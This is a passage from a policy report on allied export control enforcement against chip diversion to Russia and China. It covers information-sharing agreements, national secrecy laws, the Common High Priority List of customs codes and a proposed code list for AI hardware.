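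| BIS with four governments | United States with Australia, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland separately | BIS; partner agencies not named in Axelrod's speech | Export control violations | Mention in Axelrod's speech | In place by December 2024 |
| G7 sub-group | G7 countries, European Commission | Not named in Axelrod's speech | Russia | Joint industry guidance, 2024 | Same guidance |
| Disruptive Technology Protection Network | United States, Japan, South Korea | Police, prosecutors, customs, trade ministries | Technology transfer to "hostile nation-states" | Launch announcements, April 2024 | Meeting, about December 2024 |
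| E5 | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Export control and customs enforcement agencies | Mostly Russia | Joint guidance, 2023; joint statement, 2024 | Conference, September 2024 |

None of the dates in the last column is later than December 2024, partly because Axelrod left. He had made publicity one of his three priorities and gave 18 formal speeches in three years, so less would have been made public after his departure even if the work had continued as before.

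The network with Japan and South Korea has the remit best suited to AI chips bound for China. It draws on the Strike Force, which already treats advanced semiconductors as a priority and China as one of its main concerns. But the network's members are mostly countries where shipments of chips and equipment originate. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, it may never pass through a port in any of the three member countries.

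The United States is the only country in every row, which makes BIS the natural hub. However, a warning that South Korea gives the United States under one agreement does not automatically become available to Australia under another, because the agency that supplied it may have limited its use. Separate agreements between every pair of countries would let them share warnings directly, but five countries would need ten agreements and eleven would need 55.

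### Authorities outside the groups

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the Gulf states have no seats of their own in any of these arrangements. Their officials still cooperate with BIS, but through other channels, which are often narrower or serve another purpose.

The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits onto chips. Dutch authorities decide whether those machines may leave the country and investigate if they leave illegally. They can hear from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) indirectly, through the Commission in the G7 group or through OLAF, but neither the Commission nor OLAF can detain a machine at a Dutch airport. Giving the Netherlands a seat in an enforcement group would not close the gap between American and allied rules on chipmaking equipment, and Dutch customs officers cannot stop a sale that Dutch law permits. BIS was still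 negotiating to close that gap, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report*.

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and BIS has stationed an export control officer there. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, signed an arrangement in November 2016 with Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade, which was then responsible for export licenses. OLAF also has an arrangement with BIS, but having both does not entitle it to pass one partner's information to the other. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, so it can probably sign technical arrangements between agencies more easily than it can join a group of governments.

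The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in January 2023 that it was working to coordinate with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. More recently, the United States has expressed strong concern to Malaysia and Taiwan that semiconductor-related goods are leaking to China, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese industry body for export controls. CISTEC advised Japanese companies to keep the American view in mind. Since November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has also required licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries that the United States considers high-risk.

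BIS has had an officer in Dubai for years, but the most visible recent arrangement in the Gulf is a sales agreement. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). A deal of that size gives Washington leverage, since it can withhold later shipments if earlier ones go missing.

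The broadest meeting that includes several of these authorities is the Asian Export Control Seminar, a training event that METI helps organize to support other Asian governments in building export control systems. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia, the Netherlands and the United States all attended in February 2026. The list of 29 participating countries, regions and the EU includes no Gulf state. The seminar is a poor setting for discussing current suspects because so many delegations and several international organizations attend, but licensing officers from countries such as Malaysia and the Netherlands can meet there.

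### Changes since January 2025

As far as is publicly known, the second Trump administration has not announced an end to the E5 or to the network with Japan and South Korea. It has also signed at least one new enforcement agreement with a European partner, a sanctions memorandum with Switzerland dated 9 May 2025 (Baker McKenzie, *OFAC and Switzerland's State Secretariat for Economic Affairs (SECO) Issue Memorandum*, 2025). The administration therefore has no general objection to sharing information with allies.

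The administration's larger additions link enforcement to trade. The trade agreements commit partners to coordinate on enforcement, and the November 2026 rule allows BIS to consider import restrictions, among other penalties, for countries that tolerate evasion. In December 2025 the administration also launched Pax Silica, which METI describes as a multilateral framework for making AI supply chains more resilient. It deals with where countries buy, build and invest, and only indirectly with catching smugglers.

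The administration has dropped the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world's countries into three groups with different access to AI chips. BIS never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

At home, the emphasis has moved toward BIS's own investigators. David Peters, who now heads the enforcement branch, told a House subcommittee that the stakes of its mission had "never been higher" (Peters 2026, prepared testimony, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The president's 2026 budget proposed a 123 percent increase in funding, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, though Congress decides how much BIS gets. More agents would ease the shortage that led Axelrod to seek partners.

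Powers (2026) observed in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for CSIS, that the Commerce Department has been engaging less with industry. This could indirectly weaken the partnerships. Many useful tips come from distributors who notice a strange order, and if companies that hear less from BIS are slower to call, BIS may have less to pass on to Canada or Japan.

Japan has also tightened its own controls. Its catch-all controls used to exempt shipments to its most trusted trading partners, so an exporter could send an unlisted item to one of those countries without a license even if the buyer looked suspicious. Since 9 October 2025, METI has been able to order the exporter to apply for a license when it fears that the goods will be sent on to a country of concern. A foreign agency's warning about a distributor in a trusted country can now lead METI to stop the sale before the goods leave Japan.

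## What agencies may tell one another

A foreign agency can warn METI only if it may legally share the information it holds. Customs and export control agencies work under secrecy laws, so they can share confidential information only through a legal gateway, meaning a statute or agreement that permits the disclosure. In joint statements, "information sharing" covers everything from a briefing on smuggling methods to a bank record for use in court, and the rules for these differ greatly.

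### Five kinds of information

General trends are the easiest information to share because they don't identify anyone. An agency might report that buyers for Russia have begun ordering through newly registered firms in a particular free-trade zone. The American and European trial exchange on Russian diversion tactics shared information of this kind. Trends help a customs service decide which declarations to check more closely, but they don't identify a particular shipment.

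The names of suspects can do that, but sharing them is riskier. The suspicion may be wrong, or it may fall on an innocent company with a similar name. A leak could also warn a guilty company.

License and denial records contain what an exporter told the licensing agency and what the agency decided. A refusal is worth sharing because the buyer may try another country next. Chips that need no license leave no such record, so these records help little in stopping a trader from diverting microcontrollers. They are much more useful for AI servers, because a license file can show how many machines a buyer ordered and where it promised to install them.

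Shipment data consists of export declarations, import declarations and cargo manifests. A single entry rarely proves anything, but officials who can match one country's exports against another's imports may find goods that left the first country and never reached the second.

Evidence that can be used in court takes the longest to obtain. A prosecutor has to show where a document came from and who handled it, and often has to produce a witness whom the defense can question.

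### Customs agreements and legal assistance treaties

Customs services mostly help each other under customs mutual assistance agreements. American and foreign courts recognize these agreements as a legal basis for cooperation, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Customs Mutual Assistance Agreements (CMAA)*. The United States and Canada signed theirs in June 1984, as the Commission of Inquiry into Money Laundering in British Columbia's *Overview Report* (2020) records.

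The agreement between Britain and Canada, in force since October 2022, is a good guide to how such agreements work. Its text, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Customs Cooperation and Mutual Assistance in Customs Matters* (2023), requires each customs authority to help the other, on request or on its own initiative. Either authority can report new smuggling methods, confirm whether goods that left one country entered the other lawfully, and watch suspects, vehicles and warehouses. Requests are normally made in writing, but in urgent cases an officer can telephone and confirm in writing afterwards.

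The duty to help has wide exceptions. Either side may refuse if helping would harm its security or another substantive national interest, break its own law, or reveal commercial secrets. The agreement does not oblige either side to seize goods or arrest anyone. It is between customs authorities, and officials on each side may pass information only to colleagues on an agreed list. BIS and Global Affairs Canada are not customs authorities, so an agreement like this would not automatically cover a conversation between them.

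A customs agreement is also a poor sign of trust. By 2014 the United States had agreements with China and Belarus, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection. Canada's 2020 list included China but not Australia, New Zealand, Singapore or Malaysia. Canada has since added Britain and, in April 2026, Ukraine (*Agreement between Canada and Ukraine on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Customs Matters*, Canada Treaty Series, 2026). Agencies without a treaty can sign less formal written arrangements.

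Mutual legal assistance treaties let prosecutors in one country ask another country's government to use its legal powers to gather evidence, for example by getting a court order for a bank's records. The request usually passes through both countries' justice ministries, and a judge in the receiving country may have to approve the search or order. The process can take months. The agreement between Britain and Canada does not change these rules, so investigators cannot use a customs request to avoid them.

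### The secrecy laws

**United States.** The Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality rules (govinfo, *§ 4820. Enforcement*) bar the Commerce Department from publicly releasing license applications, licensing decisions, evidence from investigations, and information that passes between governments under international agreements, unless the secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Congress can still obtain this information. Federal officials who hold relevant information must give it to the agencies that enforce the controls, as far as protecting sources and methods allows.

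The section probably allows BIS to share information with foreign governments, although no clause expressly permits it. The section bans "public disclosure", and a confidential message to the CBSA is not public. Congress also protected information that the United States has "furnished" under international agreements, which would make little sense if BIS could furnish none. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, an opinion on an earlier law, read a similar clause as a ban on release to the public. It concerned sharing within the American government, so it supports this reading only by analogy. Congress was clearer in another national security statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, which expressly permits disclosure to allied and partner governments.

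A stricter rule covers the electronic declarations that American exporters file. Under eCFR's *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*, officials may use these declarations to enforce export laws but may not disclose them to outsiders without authorization. Exporters may not give the official filing to a foreign government for any purpose. The commerce secretary can release filings in the national interest, with limits on who sees them. An American analyst can therefore discuss a suspicious company with a Canadian colleague more freely than the filing that prompted the concern.

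**United Kingdom.** The *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005* forbids HMRC officials from disclosing information that HMRC holds in connection with its work, unless an exception applies. The Upper Tribunal held in *Gordon v (1) Information Commissioner and (2) HM Revenue & Customs* (2025) that this ban extends beyond confidential information about taxpayers.

The *Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005* lets HMRC officials disclose information to carry out HMRC's functions, or for a criminal investigation or trial, including one abroad, on a matter within HMRC's remit. They may also tell foreign officials things that help prevent or detect crime, but only if HMRC's commissioners find the disclosure to be in the public interest and it fulfills a British obligation under an agreement on the movement of people, goods or services. The E5's published documents create no binding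 obligation, so HMRC could hardly rely on them alone, and the customs agreement with Canada would be a better basis for disclosure.

A newer law has made this easier since February 2026. HMRC may now give customs information to a foreign government for use in that government's own functions, according to HMRC's *Information Disclosure Guide*. The recipient may not use it for anything else or pass it on without HMRC's consent, except under a court order. If HMRC warned Canada about the trading company in the invented consignment, the CBSA would need HMRC's consent before forwarding the name to BIS. HMRC can give general consent in advance, and doing so for all five members would spare officials from asking each time. These rules do not cover license files at the Export Control Joint Unit unless HMRC holds a copy.

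**Canada.** Section 107 of Canada's *Customs Act* (1985), as it stood in May 2026, forbids anyone to provide or use customs information except as the section permits. Officials may release information that identifies nobody, such as general trends, and information relating to Canada's national security or defense. They normally need a written agreement or arrangement to share other information with a foreign government, which may use it only for the purposes set out there. A CBSA official told a parliamentary committee in 2008 that the Privacy Act imposes similar requirements (openparliament.ca).

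The minister can also approve a disclosure that no other provision allows, if the public interest clearly outweighs the harm to privacy or to a company's competitive position. If the disclosure includes personal information, the minister must notify the Privacy Commissioner, beforehand if practicable. This exception is useful in a rare emergency but too cumbersome for sharing daily tips.

Section 318 of New Zealand's *Customs and Excise Act 2018* gives the customs service two ways to share information with foreign authorities. It can sign a written agreement with a foreign authority after consulting the Privacy Commissioner. Without an agreement, it can send information case by case to a foreign body that investigates customs offenses or other crimes punishable by imprisonment, provided it sets conditions on use and keeps a record. The service must publish its agreements, or a summary of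 any it can lawfully withhold, which makes New Zealand's arrangements easier to check than most.

Australia has no equally simple way to share a single tip. Its border officials generally need an agreement in force with the foreign government or agency, plus the recipient's undertaking to respect its limits. If the information is personal, the head of the department must also be satisfied that the disclosure is necessary for a listed purpose, such as enforcing criminal law or protecting national security. An official who discloses protected information without authority risks two years in prison.

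### A tip about a crate in Ontario

Suppose the crate of 10,000 microcontrollers is at Toronto's airport, waiting for an 8 p.m. flight. At 9 a.m., a BIS analyst notices the buyer's name and finds three items in American files. An officer who visited the trading company last year found an empty office. An export filing shows that the company bought the same chips from a supplier in Texas. An intelligence report links the company to a drone plant in Russia.

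The analyst can phone the CBSA with the company's name and address and the result of the end-use check. Axelrod said in 2023 that BIS could share what it learned from such checks with Canadian agencies to inform their licensing and enforcement. The analyst can't share the Texas filing unless someone with authority clears its release. The intelligence agency must also agree before the analyst uses its report, and it might approve only a one-sentence statement that the company is believed to supply Russian military users.

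That is enough for the CBSA to search its declarations and find the crate. Under the Customs Act, an officer can detain the goods and ask the exporter to verify the declaration, including whether the goods need a permit (Baker McKenzie, 2023). The legal ground for detention is doubt about whether the export complies with Canadian law. The American tip raises that doubt, but a breach of American rules alone would not justify keeping the crate.

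By early afternoon the officer has the distributor's purchase order, calls the appliance factory named as the end user, and learns that it ordered nothing. The CBSA now has evidence of its own that it can use without revealing anything from Washington, and it keeps the crate off the flight. If the factory had vouched for the order, the officer would have had a weaker case for holding the goods and might have had to release them. The CBSA can tell BIS what it found if a written arrangement between the two countries covers that purpose.

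Suppose emails show that the distributor's sales manager knew about the Russian buyer, and Canadian prosecutors bring charges. They can seize the emails with a Canadian warrant, but they need American help to get the rest of the evidence.

| Fact | What BIS can pass on that day | What prosecutors would need for trial |
|---|---|---|
| The trading company's office was empty | The address, date and result of the visit | The officer's report, American consent to use it, and probably the officer as a witness |
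| The company bought the same chips in Texas | Nothing from the filing without authorization | Certified sales records or a witness from the supplier |
| The company supplies a drone plant | A cleared summary, if the intelligence agency agrees | Usually another source for the same fact |
| The money came through a bank in New York | Perhaps a lead, subject to separate rules on bank reports | The bank's records, through a legal assistance request |

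If American prosecutors charged a broker in Texas instead, they would need the Canadian export declaration. The text published by the Department of Justice Canada lets officials provide customs information in response to a foreign court's subpoena in a criminal case. It also protects officials from having to give evidence about that information in legal proceedings, so American prosecutors would do well to settle before trial who could testify about the declaration.

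### Intelligence and evidence

An intelligence agency often cares more about future intelligence than about one conviction. If prosecutors rely on an intercepted message, the defense may ask how the government obtained it, and an honest answer could end the agency's access to the source, so the agency may prefer to let the case collapse. Investigators therefore use intelligence to decide where to look and then establish the same facts by ordinary means, as the CBSA did by calling the factory.

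A defendant who never learns that a case began with a foreign agency's tip cannot show that the tip was false or illegally obtained. Prosecutors may also have a duty to disclose the tip if it would help the defense. Investigators can reduce the problem by recording from the start what came from the foreign agency and what they found independently.

BIS can use secret information more easily when it acts outside the criminal courts. Under a 2020 rule, which Visual Compliance reposted as *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), it can give classified information to a court reviewing one of its decisions without showing it to the other party. This may make an Entity List addition more attractive than a prosecution when the best information comes from an ally's intelligence service, but the listed company then has little chance to correct a mistake.

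### Conditions on use

An agency that supplies information usually attaches conditions, which officials call caveats. Under the agreement between Britain and Canada, the receiving customs authority needs written consent before using information for any purpose outside the agreement. It may use evidence in customs proceedings, but must notify the supplier first. If either side learns that information it received was wrong, it must tell the other, then correct or destroy its copy.

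The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, shows why these rules exist, even if they can seem excessive when a shipment is about to leave. His case did not involve exports. In 2002 American officials detained Arar in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that the RCMP had given American agencies inaccurate information about him without proper caveats, and that the Americans had very likely relied on it. An error about a chip trader would normally do less damage, but it could still spread through several governments before anyone checked it.

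Caveats also slow good cases. Suppose Britain gives Canada a name for customs purposes only, and Canadian police later want to use it in a money-laundering inquiry. They must ask HMRC for permission, and HMRC may have to ask whoever supplied the name. Agencies can shorten this process by agreeing on standard uses in advance. For a suspected front company, those could include screening shipments, reviewing license applications and opening an investigation.

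The public record of successes is thin and comes mostly from the agencies themselves. The best American example is the drone antennas that BIS and the CBSA stopped in Alaska in 2022. According to Axelrod, CBSA officials call this kind of work "intelligence to action". The Export Enforcement Five described none of their seizures in detail. Failures are even harder to find, because an agency that never received a warning may not know that another agency had one.

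### The case for a common database

A common database of suspect companies, addresses, phone numbers and directors would help the five governments spot an order that a trader had split among their countries, as OLAF can within the EU. It would also help them notice when a trader closes one company and opens another at the same address, which they would miss if they exchanged only company names.

Sharing license refusals is a smaller step, and members of the older supplier groups have long notified each other of some refusals. But Russia belongs to one of those groups, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which makes that group a poor place to discuss Russian front companies. A separate exchange among the five could include the reason for each refusal, so a partner could tell whether the licensing agency thought the buyer was a front company or found the paperwork incomplete.

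Shipment-level customs data would be the most useful information to share, but also the most revealing. The United States and Canada have had a memorandum on exchanging import data since 1987, according to the Commission of Inquiry into Money Laundering in British Columbia, so routine exchange on a large scale is possible. However, each country uses the other's import figures to compile its own export statistics, which is less intrusive than searching them for suspects.

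Searching so much data would produce many false alarms. If 100 of a million export declarations a year involved diversion, and an automated screen caught 90 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest, officers would receive about 10,000 false alarms along with the 90 real cases. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. A second check, such as a match with a known front company's address, could sharply reduce the false alarms. Without one, the database would delay honest exporters and use up the staff time it was meant to save.

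Privacy law is a further objection, because the database would hold information about individual directors and brokers. A mistake about one of them is harder to correct once five agencies have copied it. For the database to be workable, each entry would need a named agency responsible for it, an expiry date, and a duty to send corrections to everyone who received it.

Due process is harder to provide, because telling suspects that they are in the database could ruin an investigation. American law already gives companies limited protection, since it exempts most of BIS's export control functions from the general statutes on judicial review of agency decisions, according to govinfo. An entry should therefore be a reason to ask questions, but a partner should have to find its own grounds before refusing a license or seizing goods.

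Companies also have good reason to worry, because a license application can reveal a chipmaker's customers, prices and technical plans, and the government that receives it may have a competing firm to support. Exporters who feared this might volunteer less, leaving licensing officers with worse information than before. The five could avoid most of the problem by sharing the buyer's identity and the reason for refusal but not the price or design.

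The best first step is probably a small database of refused buyers and confirmed front companies. It would use the least sensitive information and help most against traders who move from one supplier to another. It would help less with AI servers, because the United States issues most of the relevant licenses and the five would have few refusals to compare. For servers, an exchange between BIS and the country where they are supposed to stay would be more useful. Malaysian officials could check a data center much more effectively if they knew which serial numbers should be in it, but BIS would first have to trust Malaysia with exporters' license records.

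## The shared list of high-priority components

The allies also share the Common High Priority List, a set of HS codes for the parts and machines that Russia most wants for its weapons. Sharing it requires no legal gateway because the list is public and names no company. Exporters, banks and customs officers use it to decide which orders to examine closely. The United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan developed the list together, and the E5 centered its September 2023 guidance on it.

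### From wreckage to customs code

The list is based on Russian weapons recovered on the battlefield in Ukraine. Investigators take a missile or drone apart and look for the maker's mark and part number on each component. Shkurenko's presentation *Sanctions Circumvention* (2026) counted about 5,800 foreign components, using data from Ukrainian military intelligence and the KSE Institute, a research center at the Kyiv School of Economics. American companies accounted for about 68 percent of these components, led by Analog Devices and Texas Instruments.

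Part numbers are too specific for customs work. One manufacturer may sell thousands of different chips, but a customs officer sees an HS code and a short description. Officials therefore match the recovered parts to HS codes, which reduces thousands of components to a few dozen categories. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) names four of the weapons involved: the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 attack helicopter.

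The list of battlefield components also includes chipmaking machines, oscilloscopes and machine tools, which are not found in the weapons themselves. Officials added them by working backwards from recovered parts to the equipment a factory would need to make and test those parts.

The last step is to rank the codes. The criteria in BIS's *Common High Priority Items List* (2024) combine a part's importance with the difficulty of replacing it:

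- **Tier 1** is for parts that are critical to precision-guided weapons, that Russia does not make itself and that few companies in the world produce.
- **Tier 2** is for other electronics that Russia may be able to make to some extent but prefers to buy from the United States and its allies.
- **Tier 3** is for electronic parts with a wider range of suppliers, and for mechanical parts such as bearings.
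- **Tier 4** is for production and testing equipment.

A helicopter needs bearings as much as processors, but many more companies make bearings, so one refused sale harms Russia less. The governments have published these criteria without scores or counts, so outsiders can't check why a particular code is in one tier and not the next. Wreckage is also slightly out of date as evidence, because a chip in a missile that fell last month may have reached Russia years earlier.

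### The September 2023 version

The E5 published its guidance on 25 September 2023. According to BIS's *United States-Australia-Canada-New Zealand-United Kingdom Release Joint Guidance on Countering Russia Evasion* (2023), the guidance listed 45 codes, including nine with the highest priority. Those nine made up tiers 1 and 2, with another 25 codes in tier 3 and 11 in tier 4.

| HS code | Tier | What it covers |
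|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | 1 | Processors and controllers, the chips that run programs |
| 8542.32 | 1 | Memory chips |
| 8542.33 | 1 | Amplifier chips, which strengthen weak signals |
| 8542.39 | 1 | Other integrated circuits |
| 8517.62 | 2 | Equipment that sends, receives or routes voice and data, including network routers |
| 8526.91 | 2 | Radio navigation equipment, such as satellite navigation receivers |
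| 8532.21 | 2 | Tantalum capacitors, compact parts that store electric charge |
| 8532.24 | 2 | Multilayer ceramic capacitors, which do a similar job and are in almost every circuit board |
| 8548.00 | 2 | Electrical parts of machinery that have no code elsewhere in the same customs chapter |

Two of the nine codes, 8542.39 and 8548.00, cover goods that don't fit a more specific category. The 10,000 microcontrollers in the invented consignment would have been classified under 8542.31. The drone antennas that BIS and the CBSA stopped in Alaska would probably now come under 8529.10, a tier 3 code for antennas.

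Global Affairs Canada's *High priority items list subject to export controls* (2023) encourages exporters to make extra checks whenever they encounter a listed code, and gives warning signs to look for. The codes appear on commercial invoices, packing slips and air waybills, so banks and freight companies can often see them without opening a shipment.

### How the list has changed

BIS and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, published the first nine codes in an alert in May 2023. The law firm Thompson Hine's *FinCEN and BIS Issue Supplemental Joint Alert to Reinforce Continued Vigilance* interpreted the choice of HS codes as a sign that Washington wanted other countries to copy the list. American control classifications would have been harder to copy because customs services abroad don't use them.

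An EU version was circulating by late June, when *Addressing the circumvention of EU export restrictions against Russia* (2023), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, linked to it as the "List of High Priority Battlefield Items". In July, BIS published 38 codes in coordination with Britain, the EU and Japan. The four added seven more on 19 September, including codes for heavy bearings and navigation antennas, according to BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion* (2023). Six days later the E5 issued the resulting 45 codes, so Canada, Australia and New Zealand adopted a list that a different group of governments had put together.

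The common list last changed on 23 February 2024, when BIS added five codes for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts. This brought the total to 50, as BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024) noted. Britain's version, the UK government's *Russia Sanctions* (2024), has the same 50 codes and was last updated in August 2024. As of mid-2026, the American and European lists had not changed since February 2024.

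In February 2025 the EU extended its own checks to two more codes without changing the common list. It did so after switches and certain petrol-engine generators covered by the codes turned up in Iranian and Chinese drones that Russia was using. The two codes are in a separate annex, according to the European Commission's *Enhanced Due Diligence for Operators Manufacturing and/or Trading with CHP Items* (2025).

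The Commission had promised periodic adjustments, and two years without one is a long time given how much the war has changed. Coordination may have slowed, but codes this broad also need little updating, since newer processors still fall under 8542.31.

### Legal force

In the United States, the list is a notice to industry, and the export regulations impose the ban. Every item on the list needs an American license to go to Russia or Belarus, as do many other goods (Thompson Hine, *U.S., UK and EU Announce Updated List of Controlled High Priority Items*, 2023). In June 2024, BIS (2024) extended the license requirement for the two countries to another 522 six-digit codes, more than ten times as many as the common list contains. An exporter who checked only the list's 50 codes would miss most of what the law forbids. Britain also warns that its sanctions cover all the listed items but extend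 beyond them.

Global Affairs Canada slightly overstates the legal risk when it warns that failure to follow the E5's "recommendations" can lead to fines or criminal charges. A prosecutor would still have to prove a breach of Canadian export control or sanctions law, though skipping a recommended check could make it harder for a company to argue that it had acted carefully.

EU law goes further, because the EU's sanctions regulation lists the codes in an annex and attaches duties to them. If the distributor in the invented case had been in Hamburg instead of Ontario, its contract with the trading company would have needed a clause forbidding reexport to Russia, with adequate remedies if the buyer broke it. The European Commission (2024) told exporters not to sell to a buyer who refuses the clause. The distributor would also have had to assess the risk of reexport and take steps against it.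 If the microcontrollers had then turned up in Russia, the German authorities could have treated a failure to make adequate checks as a sanctions violation. Companies that sell listed goods only within the EU or to its partner countries do not have to make these checks.

The list also led the EU to ban some exports to a transit country. Since April 2026, exports to Kyrgyzstan have been forbidden under two of the listed codes, 8457.10 for metalworking machining centers and 8517.62 for communications equipment. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (Council of the European Union, 2026) gives among its reasons a surge in trade in listed goods through the country and the failure of the Kyrgyz authorities to stop reexports. The ban was the first use of the EU's anti-circumvention tool, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.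 The EEAS called the goods under 8517.62 "radios", but the code also covers ordinary network routers.

### One code for a microcontroller and an AI chip

Because control classifications depend on performance, HS codes are a poor guide to them. The European Commission's *Export-Related Restrictions for Dual-Use Goods and Advanced Technologies* (2023) explains that EU law identifies dual-use goods by technical descriptions, which have "no correlation" with customs codes. An exporter therefore can't assume that a product is unrestricted just because its code isn't in the sanctions regulation.

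The 50 codes cover goods ranging from the least to the most restricted under American export controls, according to BIS. The least restricted are classified as EAR99, the category for goods that are subject to American export law but not named on the control list. They usually need no license unless the destination, buyer or use is prohibited. The most restricted are classified as 3A090, the category for advanced AI chips.

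As bare chips, an Nvidia A100 and a basic microcontroller both fall under HS code 8542.31, but they differ greatly in computing power. Under the rule BIS issued in October 2023, a chip came under the strictest part of 3A090 if its "total processing performance" reached 4,800. A chip with a lower score could also qualify if it packed its computing power into a small area. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. A microcontroller that performs 100 million operations a second on 32-bit numbers scores 0.0032.

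An officer can stop a shipment declared to Russia on the code alone, because both chips need a license to go there. The microcontroller can normally go to China without a license, but the A100 cannot, so for a shipment declared to China the officer would need the part number, some way to look up its performance, and the current American threshold.

Codes also depend on honest declarations, though a false declaration does not always avoid the list. The Yorkshire director who described rifle sights as "low-value cameras" would today probably be swapping one listed code for another, since the list includes both telescopic sights and digital cameras. A smuggler who knows the list can declare goods under an unlisted code instead.

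### Chip, board and server

The customs code of an AI accelerator, the processor that does the heavy computing in an AI server, depends on the form in which it is shipped. The table uses the 2022 edition of the HS, which applies until the next edition takes effect in January 2028.

| Shipped as | Likely HS code | Meaning of the code | Place on the Russia list | US control classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
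| Bare chip | 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Tier 1 | 3A090 |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | None | 4A090 |
| The same board, if customs treats it as a unit in its own right | 8471.80 | Other computer units | Tier 4 | 4A090 |
| Server | 8471.50 | Processing units | Tier 3 | 4A090 |

Boards are the hardest of these to classify. A board holds one or more accelerators, plus memory and power circuits, and slots into a server. Under the HS rules, a board that connects to a computer and exchanges data with it in a usable form may count as a separate unit. Otherwise it is a part. Customs services can disagree about similar boards, though exporters can ask for a binding ruling. An exporter trying to avoid attention can declare the code for parts, which is not among the 50 on the list.

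The tiers rank items by their importance to Russian weapons, so they make little sense for AI hardware. Even a very expensive AI server is in tier 3, with diodes and plugs. BIS may not have given AI servers much thought. Its published examples of control classifications within the 50 codes include 3A090 but not 4A090, which covers computers and boards containing 3A090 chips, even though one of the 50 codes, 8471.50, covers servers. The examples may not be complete, however.

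American controls handle the change of form better. A server comes under 4A090 because of the chip inside it, so an accelerator remains controlled after it is mounted on a board. Under a similar EU rule for dual-use goods, an uncontrolled product that contains a controlled component may need a license if the component is the product's principal element and can feasibly be removed or used for another purpose. Officials weigh the component's quantity, value and technical know-how to decide whether it is the principal element. The customs code does not show whether a product meets the American or EU criteria.

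### A list for AI chips bound for China

The E5 governments are not known to have published a comparable list for China. One would be easy to write, since the four codes in the table cover the main forms in which AI hardware is shipped. A fifth code, 8542.32, could cover the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The best argument for such a list is that customs officers can act on codes immediately. Declarations in Taiwan, Malaysia and China all carry a code, and an officer can search for it without technical training. Governments could compare one country's recorded exports with another's imports to investigate where missing servers went. Analysts already do something similar for Russia, although the KSE Institute's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) warns that official figures for listed goods may be incomplete. AI chips also fit two of the three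 criteria for tier 1, because they are critical to their purpose and few companies make the best ones. The third criterion, a lack of domestic production, fits China less well than Russia, since Chinese companies make their own AI chips.

Prices would make the codes more useful. The invented consignment contained 10,000 processors worth $40,000 in total, or $4 each. If an AI accelerator sells for $20,000, a box of two has the same code and the same total value. Customs could tell the two shipments apart by dividing the declared value by the number of chips, and then look only at processors worth more than, say, $5,000 each. A smuggler could declare a false price, but the bank payment or the original seller's export declaration might reveal the real one.

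The first objection is that ordinary trade can hide diversion. Kyrgyzstan was a small market for the listed goods before 2022, so a surge there stood out. Malaysia and Singapore assemble, test and distribute chips for the world, and thousands of restricted accelerators could pass through them without much effect on the trade totals for HS code 8542.31. The servers are easier to spot in the statistics because there are fewer of them, but both countries are also building data centers that need them for lawful reasons.

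A list for China would also lack the kind of evidence behind the Russian one, which drew on parts recovered from the wreckage of weapons. Governments can't recover parts from Chinese data centers in the same way, so they would have to start from the performance thresholds that the United States has set. Countries that don't share those thresholds might not agree that the goods deserve attention.

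HS codes were useful against Russia because there were so many parts to cover. Few companies make AI hardware, so the governments could list the restricted products by name and model number. This list would be more precise than any HS code and could fit on a page or two. However, it would need updating with each new product, and a dishonest exporter would leave the model name off the invoice.

Serial numbers are more useful than model numbers. An officer in Penang can use a model number to identify a restricted server in a crate. The serial number, checked against the maker's records, could show that the server was sold to a data center in Johor, which has no obvious reason to ship it to Hong Kong. Smugglers can swap labels or strip out the boards, so an officer may have to open the machine or switch it on to be sure. Officers also have to choose which crates to open, and a short list of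 codes combined with a price threshold is probably the cheapest tool for doing so. The most useful addition to the present list would be 8473.30, because boards can be shipped under that code without attracting notice.

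## Joint alerts and warning signs for companies and banks

Customs officers can use prices and customs codes to decide which shipments to inspect, but sellers and banks deal with the buyer before the goods ship. Since 2022, governments have tried to reach sellers and banks through joint alerts, which are public notices in which two or more agencies describe how buyers have been getting around export controls. These alerts usually list red flags, meaning features of a transaction that should make a company or bank inquire further before going ahead.

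Alerts give companies information from many cases, which no single seller could assemble. They also make it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know the warning signs. Before 2022, a distributor that sold chips to a four-month-old trading company could say that nobody in the business thought this odd. That excuse has been weak since September 2023, when five governments published a description of this kind of buyer.

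### What American law means by knowledge

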